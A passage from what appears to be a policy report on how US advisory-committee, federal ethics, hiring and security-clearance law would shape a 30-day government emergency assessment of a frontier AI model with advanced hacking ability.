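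Finding a balanced membership could take longer than any of this. Agencies are supposed to consider whom the committee's advice would affect and to conduct "broad outreach". If the likely recommendation is to hold back a model, the affected groups include its developer, rival developers, the software companies whose products contain the flaws, and the hospitals and utilities that run those products. Six seats leave little room to represent all of these groups, and people with the right technical skills often have ties to one of them.

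### Shorter notice and closed meetings

The Secretariat may approve a shorter notice period before the charter is filed "in exceptional circumstances". The agency head can also shorten the notice period for a meeting, but must publish the reasons in the notice. If the department used both powers, the Secretary could approve the determination on day 3, the Secretariat could reply on day 4, and the Federal Register could publish both notices on day 9 at its usual speed. The experts could then meet on day 10. The department would still have to write the determination, file the charter, balance the membership and find a federal officer to attend.

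A committee that the President creates by directive is quicker to set up, because the GSA consultation and the seven-day notice before filing apply only to committees that an agency creates at its own discretion. The President's committee still needs a charter. Under the statute, the President can waive notice of a meeting for reasons of national security, although GSA's regulation provides only for shortening the notice to less than seven days. With a directive on day 2 and a charter on day 3, six experts could be advising the government before the end of the first week. Whether the White House would issue a directive that fast probably depends on how alarmed it already was.

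None of this makes the meeting private. The Act opens committee meetings to the public and lets interested people attend and submit written statements. To close all or part of a meeting, the President or the agency head must decide in writing, with reasons, that one of the grounds in the Government in the Sunshine Act applies. That 1976 law lists ten grounds, and three of them could well cover a discussion of a dangerous AI model:

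- the discussion would reveal properly classified information;
- it would reveal trade secrets or confidential commercial information, such as how a company trained the model;
- it would reveal information too early and so seriously frustrate something the agency plans to do.

The commercial ground might matter most in the first days, because much of the sensitive information would come from the developer and would not yet be classified.

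An agency that closes a meeting must still publish a notice giving the committee's name, the time and purpose of the meeting, a summary of the agenda and the legal ground for closing it. Like a PRA notice, this could alert foreign hacking groups. The agency must also keep detailed minutes and issue a summary of the committee's closed work at least once a year.

The public may also inspect anything the committee receives or produces, including drafts and working papers, unless it is exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to government records. Officials could withhold classified results and trade secrets, but an expert's blunt email about a particular company might be harder to protect.

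Members may gather information, do research and analyse facts together without notice or an open meeting, as long as they leave deliberation for the formal session. This saves a little time, because once the charter is on file, the experts could read the test results and run their own tests during the notice period.

### Getting advice without a committee

CAISSI has several ways to avoid these steps, and each costs something different.

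Calling the six experts separately carries the least legal risk. It would also stay below the PRA's threshold, unless officials asked the developers the same questions. But officials wanted the experts to argue with each other, and separate calls prevent that. If one expert believes the model succeeded only because its targets contained well-known flaws, and another knows why this is wrong, an official who may not fully understand either point has to relay the argument between them.

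A single joint session would probably be lawful too. GSA's regulation excludes groups whose members give individual advice. It also excludes small gatherings of experts, as long as the group does not meet regularly and make joint recommendations. Officials would need to take the notes themselves, hold no vote and accept no joint statement. The risk grows if the same group keeps meeting. By about day 15 officials would have test results and want the same six people back, and after a few meetings on one question the group would look much like the kind the appeals court described in the Clinton case. For later consultations, officials could go back to separate calls or vary who attends. In *Nader v. Baroody* (1975), a court approved a White House programme that brought in an entirely new group every two weeks.

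Federal officials can meet among themselves as often as they like, but this exemption covers only full-time and permanent part-time employees. CAISSI therefore cannot extend it to the six experts by giving them temporary appointments. Many committee members already hold such appointments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape*. The two engineers whom officials want to borrow from AI companies can run tests and report the results as staff. If they became voting members of a panel that drafted recommendations, however, lawyers might conclude that the panel no longer consisted entirely of permanent officials. Inviting one of the six experts to a single panel meeting would not raise the same concern.

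A contractor can also assemble and run a panel. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the Environmental Protection Agency had hired a firm to convene experts on the health effects of benzene. The agency had suggested some of the members and its staff attended, but the appeals court in Washington held that FACA did not apply because the firm had set up and managed the panel. CAISSI would have to leave the contractor in actual control, which would be awkward when the question changes daily. It would also need a contract, but if a suitable one were already in place, a panel might start within days.

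The National Academies, the private scientific bodies that Congress chartered to advise the government, have their own section of the Act. An agency may use advice from one of their committees only if no federal official managed or controlled the committee and the Academy certifies that it substantially followed separate requirements, such as naming the committee's members and publishing its report. Academy studies often take more than a year, but the Academies can work much faster. In March 2020 they set up a standing committee on the coronavirus at the government's request, and it answered some of the White House's questions within days. An equivalent committee on AI would need to exist, or nearly exist, before the emergency.

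The last option is to place the six experts on a subcommittee of an existing committee. The statute's definition includes subcommittees, but GSA's regulation generally exempts them from the Act's requirements if they report only to the parent committee. The experts could then meet in private without notice. The parent committee's charter must provide for subcommittees. If an agency created the parent committee at its own discretion and any of the six are not already members, the agency must first complete the same consultation and written determination as for a new committee.

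The subcommittee may not give its advice directly to CAISSI. The parent committee must first deliberate on it at its own meeting, with notice. If the parent adopts the subcommittee's findings without discussion, the subcommittee's meetings become subject to the same rules. With a willing parent, the six could start work in perhaps the second week, and the parent could consider their findings in the fourth.

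### Committees that the Act does not reach

Congress exempted the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve from FACA. In 2010 it also exempted any committee of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that the Director determines cannot comply for reasons of national security. The NSA has no exemption of its own in the statute, despite its role in the voluntary review.

This could be the quickest private route for the six experts, because the current Director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton could sign the determination and have the intelligence office convene the group. The experts could then give a joint recommendation in closed session, without a charter or a public notice. The exemption covers committees that the intelligence office establishes or uses, so officials would have a weaker claim to it if the Commerce Department picked the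 members and ran the meetings while the intelligence office was involved in name only. Experts from universities might also hesitate to join a panel under the intelligence agencies.

The Secretary of Homeland Security has a broader power under Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which lets the Secretary create advisory committees and exempt them from FACA without any finding about national security. The Secretary must publish a Federal Register notice announcing the committee, its purpose and its members. That may discourage some experts, but the department would not have to consult GSA, meet FACA's balance requirement or hold open meetings. The department includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the job of measuring models' cyber capabilities, so a panel on AI hacking would fit the department's work. The Secretary could plausibly have the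 six experts meeting within a week.

The department used this power for its main channel to industry, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. From 2006 until the department ended it in March 2025, the council let officials and companies in fields such as energy, finance and communications discuss threats and give joint advice in confidence. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the department to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board under section 871 too. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The board ceased to exist after the new administration revoked the order and dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

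The legal power still exists even though both bodies have ended. But without a successor body in place, the Secretary would have to choose members, settle how they handle company secrets and publish the notice during the emergency. Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act give companies another protected way to talk to the government and to each other, under separate conditions.

### Who advises on AI now

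The most prominent committee is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). President Trump re-established it in January 2025 with up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team* lists David Sacks and Michael Kratsios as co-chairs, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the members. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump has asked the council for a report on the risks of AI, in a statement that ABC News carried in November 2026.

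PCAST is subject to FACA, so it normally deliberates in public. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the previous council, under President Biden, considered its report on AI in research for approval at a livestreamed meeting in April 2024. The present council could host a subcommittee for the six experts. That would solve the charter problem, but Meta develops frontier models and Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company that does, so both would have a stake in advice to hold back a model. A rival developer would point this out.

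The Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, can meet in private if its voting members are all federal officials, because FACA would not apply. Under the reasoning in *Cheney*, its officials could also hear from company executives at length without making them members. The group would therefore be easy to convene, but outsiders would have difficulty learning whose advice it took.

Congress created a third body, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the President and the rest of the executive branch. In a draft report for the incoming administration, NAIAC (2025) described its mandate as covering the science of AI, the workforce, American competitiveness, and governance and accountability. That mandate suits the example better than PCAST's does. But a committee created by an Act of Congress has to file a new charter every two years, and it can do nothing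 else until it has filed. Before relying on NAIAC, officials would have to check that its charter was current and that enough members were still serving.

### What courts do when an agency breaks the law

The best recent test of FACA comes from climate policy. In March 2025 the Energy Department created a Climate Working Group of five people known for their scepticism about mainstream climate science. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then used the group's report to support repealing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The department had filed no charter and published no notice, and the public learned of the group only when it had finished. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025), an advocacy group that sued with the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in its complaint that officials had also broken the balance requirement by choosing members with a single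 point of view.

The government replied that the Climate Working Group had met only to exchange facts or information with officials, which GSA's regulation exempts from FACA. Judge William Young of the federal court in Massachusetts rejected this argument in an *Order* (Young, 2025) of 17 September. He wrote that the exemption is for loose, changing groups whose purpose is conversation, like the one in *Nader v. Baroody*. This group had a defined membership and produced a report that advocated an approach to policy, and he said that calling the report a mere literature review "borders on sophistry". Young relied on *Heartwood v. U.S. Forest Service* (2006), in which the judge applied FACA to a group that had drafted an ecological assessment for the Forest Service, even though the agency had told its members not to make recommendations.

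The six experts could easily end up in the same position as the Climate Working Group. If CAISI asked them for "just the technical facts" about a model and they sent back a written assessment that weighed the risks of release, the instruction to avoid recommendations would probably not protect the group. The risk comes from the group producing a written assessment, so it is much safer for an official to take notes on each expert's opinion and then write the assessment alone.

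The plaintiffs won, but the remedies were modest and slow. They had asked Judge Young to stop the group from meeting, to release its records and to bar the two agencies from relying on the report, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025). Young refused an early injunction because the plaintiffs could still challenge any final decision that relied on the report. The government shutdown then halted the case from 22 October to 5 December. Around the time it resumed, the Justice Department stopped contesting the claim, and Young gave the Energy Department two weeks to hand over the records, as reported in E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*.

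In January 2026 Young ordered the release of more emails and of the names of federal employees who had commented on the draft. He issued his final judgment on 30 January, more than five months after the complaint. He declared that the group was an advisory committee and that disclosure had repaired the harm to the plaintiffs, and he dismissed the EPA from the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025). He did not bar anyone from using the report.

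Other courts have gone further. Young's order cites a 1989 case in which a judge temporarily restrained the National Economic Commission, which advised on the federal deficit. In *Alabama-Tombigbee Rivers Coalition v. Department of the Interior* (1994), an appeals court upheld an order that barred the Fish and Wildlife Service from using a scientific panel's report on whether the Alabama sturgeon, a fish, was endangered. The appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, later described such an order as a last resort.

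FACA has no fines or criminal penalties of its own, so an official who misjudges it faces much less personal risk than one who breaks the spending or conflict-of-interest laws, but the government's decision would be at risk. If the government restricted an AI developer's model on a panel's advice, the developer would have the money and the motive to sue. It could also claim immediate financial harm, which the climate plaintiffs could not, so a court would be more likely to grant it an injunction. Even if the restriction survived, the company might obtain the panel's emails.

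### Is openness worth the time?

The Climate Working Group illustrates what FACA is for. The records that Young made the government release include an April 2025 email in which an Energy Department appointee told the members which clauses of the Clean Air Act were most relevant to policymaking, to help with "targeting your work". Another promised them a new "interim/rushed" deadline from the EPA, the agency that wanted to use the report. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes these records and adds that the EPA's proposal cited the report 22 times. The Fund was on the winning side, but the quotations come from the government's own documents.

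An AI panel could go wrong in the same way. Officials who wanted to clear or block a model could choose six experts who already agreed with them and present the result as independent advice. Commercial interests make this worse, because the people who best understand a frontier system often work for its developer or a competitor, and competitors stand to gain a great deal if the panel recommends delaying the release.

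However, setting up a new committee could take up most of a 30-day assessment before the first meeting. The Federation of American Scientists, which supports advisory committees and wants agencies to fund them better, would drop the requirement to consult GSA. Its memo also cites a Government Accountability Office figure of about $373 million for 960 committees in 2019, or roughly $390,000 each, so the consultation has some use as a check on waste. In the example, dropping it would save about three working days. The two notice periods and writing the determination take much longer, and a hacking group could read the notices.

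FACA also gives officials in a hurry a reason to telephone experts one at a time. Its requirements apply to joint advice, so officials who consult experts individually do not have to balance the list, keep minutes or tell the public whom they consulted. Developers would be among the people with the most to offer on such calls. Once the danger had passed, CAISSI could publish the names of those it consulted and a short account of their disagreements. This would take perhaps a day's work, but FACA does not require it.

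## Can an AI company's engineer work for the government for a few weeks?

The government could probably appoint an engineer from an AI company within about two weeks, for up to 60 days. Conflicts of interest are the harder problem. Federal criminal law bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and many of the people who understand frontier models best own shares in the companies that build them. The law has no emergency exception, but an official can waive the ban in writing and could legally do so within days.

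### Three hiring routes

Ordinary federal hiring, in which an agency advertises a job and ranks the applicants, is too slow to consider here. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, identifies three faster routes but estimates that even these routinely take three to six months.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres lend staff to an agency while continuing to pay them. It excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. OpenAI has nonprofit and for-profit parts, so its eligibility might depend on which part employs the engineer. The two engineers in the 30-day example would almost certainly need another route. The Act would better suit some of the six outside experts, such as someone at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates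 AI models. But the agency has to certify a new lender and negotiate an agreement with it, which is hard to do quickly.

Under 5 U.S.C. 3109, an agency may appoint experts and consultants from anywhere, including companies. Despite the general ban on unpaid work, they may work for the agency unpaid while still drawing a company salary. But a regulation forbids them to do work that the agency's regular employees already do, or to fill in during staff shortages. The Commerce Department already has regular employees who test AI models. An engineer who ran the same hacking tests would probably break the rule, so lawyers would have to define a narrower job, such as explaining why the model behaves as it does under test, which would also take time.

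The third route fits the example best. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps a list called Schedule A of positions that agencies may fill without the usual examination of candidates. One entry covers temporary jobs "for which a critical hiring need exists". The appointment lasts up to 30 days, and the agency can extend it once, by another 30, if the work is essential to its operations. The engineer may do the same work as regular staff. The Institute thinks an agency could conceivably hire someone this way in days or a couple of weeks. If the engineer started on day 12, a 30-day appointment would run to day 41, well past the assessment deadline.

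Schedule A has no unpaid option, so the engineer would have to accept a government salary. The top base rate on the general federal pay scale was about $163,000 a year in 2025, or $625 a day, while the best-paid frontier researchers earn seven or eight figures a year. The pay gap may not matter for a month, especially if the company keeps paying the engineer.

Much of the delay comes from problems that no hiring authority fixes. Hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to distinguish good candidates from those who only seem good, and several agencies may chase the same few people. The Institute also warns that employers may resist lending staff when a crisis makes them most valuable. In the example, rival developers would be checking their own models for the same ability that week. The Institute's report considers only US citizens, which leaves out much of the field. People who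 were not citizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022.

A willing candidate may also worry about politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director of CAISI for four days. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the joining process, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. A Democratic congressman gave a different explanation in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, writing that many people believe the administration's hostility to Anthropic drove the decision (Khanna, 2026). Whichever account is right, an engineer from a company out of favour with the White House would have reason to hesitate.

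### What special government employee status changes

An agency can give "special government employee" (SGE) status to someone it has hired by one of these routes. Before the person starts, the agency must estimate in good faith that they will work no more than 130 of the next 365 days. It needs no outside permission and can give the status to any number of people. A 30-day appointment under Schedule A easily qualifies.

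The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch, lists sections 203, 205, 208 and 209 of the federal criminal code as the conflict-of-interest laws that apply to people while they are in office. Section 207 applies after they leave. Special government employee (SGE) status greatly changes how some of these laws apply, but it does not change the most important one, section 208.

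| Section of 18 U.S.C. | What it bans | Effect of SGE status |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | Working on a matter that affects one's own finances | None: the ban applies in full |
| 209 | Taking outside pay for government work | Lifts the ban, so a company can go on paying its engineer |
| 203 and 205 | Representing others before the government while in office | Narrows the ban to matters the person worked on, plus matters pending in the agency after more than 60 days' service in a year |
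| 207 | Representing others to the government after leaving | Keeps the permanent ban on specific matters the person worked on; the one-year ban on senior officials contacting their old agency applies only after 60 days' service |

The permanent ban in section 207 covers communications meant to influence the government. An engineer who had assessed a rival's model could return to their company and work on anything, but could never speak for the company to the Commerce Department about that assessment. Congress left an exception for purely scientific or technical information that a former official supplies under procedures the agency accepts. Employers may still be more cautious than the law requires, so the ban could affect an engineer more than its wording suggests. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers tell staff that substantial work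 on a matter as an SGE rules out work on the same matter when they return.

### An engineer with $2 million in unvested shares

Suppose one of the two engineers is on leave from a private company, Developer A, and holds $2 million in restricted stock units. These are promised shares that vest, or become the employee's, in instalments over several years if the employee stays. CAISSI wants the engineer to test the model of Developer B, whose phone call started the emergency.

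Section 208 makes it a crime for a federal employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if the employee knows it will have a direct and predictable effect on their own finances. Giving advice and investigating both count as taking part, so the ban covers running the tests as well as writing the conclusions. An assessment of one company's model is almost certainly a particular matter. The remaining question is whether an assessment of Developer B's model would directly and predictably affect the value of shares in Developer A.

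The government's assessment of B's model would very likely affect the value of the engineer's holding in A, because the two companies compete for the same customers. If the assessment led the government to hold back B's model, some of B's customers would probably turn to A. If that raised A's value by only 1 percent, the engineer's holding would gain $20,000. The engineer could also lose money if officials restricted every model with the same hacking ability and A was close to having one. Section 208 applies in both cases, however small the gain or loss and whether or not the engineer would be honest.

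A lawyer could argue that the tests' effect on A's value is not "direct". CAISSI has no power to restrict a model, so the tests would affect A's value only if other officials acted on them and customers then switched. Under the Office of Government Ethics' regulations, an effect is not direct if it depends on speculative events. The argument has been weaker since June 2026, when the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model. The Food and Drug Administration also already counts stakes in competing products when it screens its outside advisers for conflicts. An engineer would be unwise to rely on the argument, because a violation carries up to one year in prison, or five if it is wilful. The government can seek civil penalties instead.

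The engineer would have a conflict of interest even without the shares. In ethics agreements that the Office of Government Ethics publishes, officials acknowledge that the law treats some others' interests as their own, including those of a spouse, a minor child and any organisation that employs them. An engineer on unpaid leave is still an employee, so Developer A's interests would count as the engineer's own. Resigning with a promise of the old job back would not help, because the law also counts the interests of a future employer with whom the person has an arrangement.

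Federal regulations exempt small shareholdings. An employee may hold up to $15,000 in shares of a company named in a case they work on. The limit is $25,000 for companies that the case affects but doesn't name, as B's case affects A. But both exemptions cover only publicly traded securities, so shares in a private developer don't qualify at any value, and a $2 million stake is 80 times the higher limit. Neither exemption covers an employer's interests. A university researcher with $20,000 in Alphabet shares and no other stake in the industry could therefore help assess B's model without a waiver.

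### Ways to solve the conflict

The simplest remedy is recusal, or staying out of the matters that cause the conflict. It needs no approval and takes effect at once. It works well for an engineer who modernises a tax system and avoids decisions about one contractor, but the emergency assessment is about the AI industry itself. An engineer who stayed out of everything that might affect Developer A could not test Developer B's model, compare the 12 developers or help officials decide what to do next. The engineer might still do general work, such as building test equipment that CAISSI could use on any model. That has some value, but hardly enough to justify recruiting someone in a hurry.

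The engineer could sell the shares to avoid the conflict, but cannot sell any that have not vested, and leaving the company usually forfeits those. Developer A could agree to vest them early. SGE status makes this easier, because early vesting might otherwise count as pay for government work under section 209. The engineer would still need a buyer for shares in a private company, and would owe tax on the proceeds. Regular employees who sell to avoid a conflict can defer capital gains tax by getting a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics, but the tax code excludes SGEs. Even after selling, the engineer would have to leave Developer A, and few people would give up a job and much of their wealth for a month's work.

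Section 208(b)(1) allows a waiver. The engineer must first fully disclose the interest. The official responsible for the appointment, here the Secretary of Commerce or a delegate, must then decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the engineer's work. The regulations list factors to consider, including the value of the interest, its share of the person's total assets, the sensitivity of the matter and the need for the person's services. Two million dollars could easily be most of a young engineer's wealth, so the case for a waiver would have to rest on the other factors. For example, the waiver could cover a single assessment and let the engineer run tests, while permanent staff with no stake repeated the important ones and wrote the conclusions.

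An official could sign such a waiver within a few days. The regulations require the official to consult the Office of Government Ethics only "when practicable", and to send the office a copy of the waiver afterwards. The official must sign the waiver before the work starts, because it cannot excuse anything already done. In practice, the timing depends on the agency's ethics lawyers, who have little to guide them. The Federation of American Scientists, writing about advisory committees, says no public guidance shows which conflicts get waivers. An engineer with a $2 million stake therefore cannot find out beforehand whether they have any chance of getting one.

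Section 208(b)(3) has a more generous test, but only for SGEs who serve on FACA committees. The official must certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The same engineer might therefore get a waiver more easily as a member of a chartered panel than as a CAISI tester. But the committee's charter and notices would take one to four weeks of the month, and the engineer would be giving advice instead of running tests.

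Section 208 does not apply to contractors because it covers only government officers and employees. An agency facing "unusual and compelling urgency" can skip full competition for a contract, and a losing bidder's protest does not automatically suspend the work. A new task order under a standing contract usually takes a few weeks. But the contracting officer must also check the company receiving the contract for conflicts of interest, and hiring Developer A to test Developer B's model would be a clear conflict. A contract with a nonprofit evaluator or a neutral security firm would make more sense, though it would not bring in this engineer.

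The White House budget office also requires agencies to keep enough in-house expertise to judge a contractor's work. CAISI's small staff would have to check the results, and a contractor could advise them but not direct them.

The simplest way to use the engineer's knowledge is to telephone. Someone who gives occasional advice and receives no appointment is not a government employee, so none of these statutes apply. Over a month, though, an adviser can easily become an employee. In 1977 the Justice Department concluded that an informal adviser to the President did not become an employee by having private conversations with him, but did by calling and chairing meetings of federal staff on a current issue. An engineer who came to CAISSI's offices every day and took assignments from its managers would look much more like staff than an outside adviser. Officials also could not freely share B's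 trade secrets with an outsider who works for its competitor, so the engineer would be commenting on a partial description.

Section 208 has no emergency exception and would still apply if the President declared a national emergency. The Defense Production Act has a separate arrangement for unpaid advisers from industry, with its own conditions. In the example, the government's realistic options are a few phone calls with the engineer on the first day or a narrow waiver in the second week.

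### The Sacks waivers

The best-known recent waivers went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in early 2025, serving as an SGE. Before the 5 March 2025 waiver, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to an official memo reported by Fortune (2025). The White House counsel, David Warrington, then waived any remaining conflict in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever. A senator's letter challenging the decision, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites section 208(b)(1) as the basis for the waiver.

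Sacks also received a waiver for AI. NPR reported that he had sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and his firm kept more than 400 stakes in technology companies connected to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous and objective analysis.

The March waiver helps the engineer less than it might seem to. It concerned rules for a whole industry, while the engineer would judge a single company's model, where a personal stake could do more damage. It also came 44 days after the inauguration, although the sales presumably took up part of that time. Still, it shows how much discretion the law leaves to the official who signs, since even a waiver that critics consider indefensible protects its holder unless a court rules otherwise.

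Officials have also waived conflicts of interest that concern individual companies. *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (Raw Story, July 2026) relayed a report that the government had let a Securities and Exchange Commission investigator hold stock in companies under investigation. The investigator's name was blacked out in the document. This case is closer to the engineer's position than the Sacks waivers are, and it drew similar criticism.

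Sacks's service also tested the 130-day limit. In September 2025, senators sent him a letter asking how many days he had worked (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Any day on which an SGE does more than trivial work normally counts as a whole day. According to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026), he left the post in March 2026 because his days had run out, having served them on and off over about 14 months. An engineer could spread their days out in the same way. A company might release someone for two days a week when it would not release them for a month, although that is too slow for the first 30 days of an emergency.

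### The Tech Force's terms

The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in late 2025, is the government's main programme for borrowing engineers from companies. Members serve for one or two years, and some are on unpaid leave from partner companies. By November 2026 the programme had brought in about 500 engineers (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), roughly half the target for the first group (FedScoop, 2026, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*). It started after the administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government.

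The main legal obstacle was section 209, the ban on outside pay. The programme's members serve too long to be special government employees, so the ban applies to them in full, and their company shares would keep vesting while they worked for the government. The Office of Personnel Management called the question of whether this was lawful "an existential challenge" for the programme. In January 2026 it put the question to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding.

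The written answer, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), came on 3 March. It concluded that members can generally keep shares that a company awarded before they joined, because the payment rewards past work and not government service. The reasoning depends on several facts:

- the company awarded the shares in the ordinary course, on a fixed schedule, before it nominated the employee;
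- the company treats employees who take leave for comparable reasons equally well;
- the employee works on discrete technical projects and does not make policy;
- the employee stays out of any matter that affects the company.

The last condition matters most for an AI emergency. OPM told the lawyers to assume it was met, so the opinion does not explain how an engineer could satisfy section 208 while assessing the industry they came from. The opinion also leaves out start-ups, whose share awards follow less settled practices, and this might exclude some smaller AI developers. The engineer in the example does not need the opinion, because an SGE is exempt from section 209, but section 208 is still the obstacle.

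OPM sent its question on 19 January and got an oral answer on 4 February, 16 days later. The written opinion came 43 days after the question. At that pace, a new legal question that came up during the emergency would use up at least half of the 30 days, unless the lawyers treated it as urgent.

Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, has promised additional limits. For example, the Tech Force would not put someone from a company in a position to make a purchasing decision, according to Fortune (2026). Ethics experts and public-sector lawyers interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) were sceptical of the arrangement. In August 2026, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked OPM's inspector general to examine Kupor's financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner (*IG must investigate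 OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*).

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They kept their civilian jobs, and their unit, Detachment 201, expected each of them to serve about 120 hours a year.

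Once an officer is commissioned in the Reserve, the Army can use that person without a new appointment each time. The conflict of interest remains, because section 208 also covers military officers, and the law classifies many reservists on short periods of duty as SGEs. An executive who advised the Army on recruiting or training could probably avoid trouble by staying out of decisions about the executive's own company, but would need a waiver to judge a rival's model. CAISSI is in the Commerce Department, so it could borrow such an officer only by agreement with the Army. A civilian reserve corps would also appoint people in advance.

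### How strict should the rules be?

In 1961, before Congress rewrote these laws, President Kennedy warned that rules of this kind could create "wholly unnecessary obstacles to recruiting qualified people". The Office of Legal Counsel quoted him in its Tech Force opinion, and OPM makes a similar argument. The argument is strongest for frontier AI. If only a few hundred people know how to draw a dangerous ability out of a new model, and nearly all of them own shares in a developer, a strict rule leaves the government with less capable testers. A wrong assessment could do much more harm than an engineer making $20,000 from the assessment.

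The Institute for Law & AI adds that people who serve for a few weeks have fewer opportunities to act on a conflict, though the government also has less time to correct one. Having fewer opportunities doesn't seem to reduce the risk in this example, because the engineer's single opportunity would be a decision about whether a direct competitor could sell its newest product. That decision might be worth more than anything else a federal tester does in a career.

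Another argument for strictness is how other companies might react. Developer B is cooperating voluntarily and would be handing over an unreleased model, perhaps with the safeguards removed. If it learned that an employee of Developer A would run the tests, it might refuse, or share as little as possible and insist on lawyers at every step. This could happen even if the engineer was fair, because the engineer would return to A knowing what B's model can do and where it fails. A company that lost sales because of the assessment would also bring up the tester's shareholdings in court.

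These drawbacks matter less when someone else could do the engineer's work, which is probably true for some tasks. The Institute points out that doctoral students and other academic researchers often work at the technical frontier without yet holding company shares, and that federally funded research centres employ a much higher proportion of people with security clearances. National laboratories and nonprofit evaluators also have useful staff. An agency should probably try these sources first, and ask for a waiver only when it can name the skill it could not find elsewhere. A waiver that recorded this search would also be easier to defend.

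Officials can get some of what they want from the engineer without hiring them. Developer A's staff can explain the company's methods for measuring hacking ability to CAISSI while openly representing the company. CAISSI's own testers could then apply those methods to B's model.

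## How soon can an outside expert see classified information?

An outside expert who has never held a security clearance normally waits three to eight months to see classified information. An interim clearance can cut this to two or three weeks. In an emergency, an agency head can also disclose classified information to an uncleared person on the same day, but the test for doing so is narrow, and an early assessment might not meet it. Much of the work in the 30-day example needs no clearance, so officials should first decide which of the six experts and two engineers need access.

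### Which parts of the assessment are secret

In the example, secrecy arises mainly at the NSA, because the process for measuring models' cyber abilities under Executive Order 14409 is classified. The threshold that makes a model "covered" is classified too, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Officials have good reasons for this secrecy, since a leaked benchmark built on real software flaws or foreign spies' methods would help attackers, and developers could train their models on a published one. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but recipients would still need clearances to see the classified parts.

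CAISSI's evaluations are mostly unclassified, although its agreements with developers also allow classified testing. Without a clearance, a newcomer could run the model against practice targets, read the developer's test results and judge whether the testers tried hard enough. The developer would want its information kept confidential, but the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The newcomer would need a clearance to use the NSA's benchmark, to see what foreign hacking groups can already do, or to learn about software flaws that the government has kept secret.

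Some results could become classified during the work. Suppose an uncleared engineer at CAISI found that the model could break into equipment that the military uses. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, the engineer would have to protect the finding and send it to an agency with authority over the subject. That agency would have 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Meanwhile, the engineer could not safely discuss it with the six experts.

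### The ordinary process

People cannot apply for their own clearances and must be sponsored by an agency or by a company with classified government work. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), the main order on access to classified information, counts consultants and contractors as employees for this purpose. CAISI could therefore sponsor an expert it had appointed as a consultant, but an expert who only advised it informally by phone would normally have no sponsor.

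The process then has four stages.

1. The sponsor chooses a level. Secret covers information whose release could cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret covers "exceptionally grave damage".
2. The candidate gives fingerprints and fills in a long form about the past ten years' addresses and jobs, as well as relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use.
3. Investigators check records and, for Top Secret, interview the candidate and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, performs about 95 percent of the government's investigations.
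4. The sponsoring agency usually weighs the results and decides. Specialists call this stage adjudication.

An expert who receives a clearance signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement and may see only the secrets the work requires. Access to some of the most sensitive material, called sensitive compartmented information, requires a further review and a separate briefing. Agencies usually keep intercepted communications in these compartments, so seeing much of the NSA's data on foreign hackers would probably require these extra steps.

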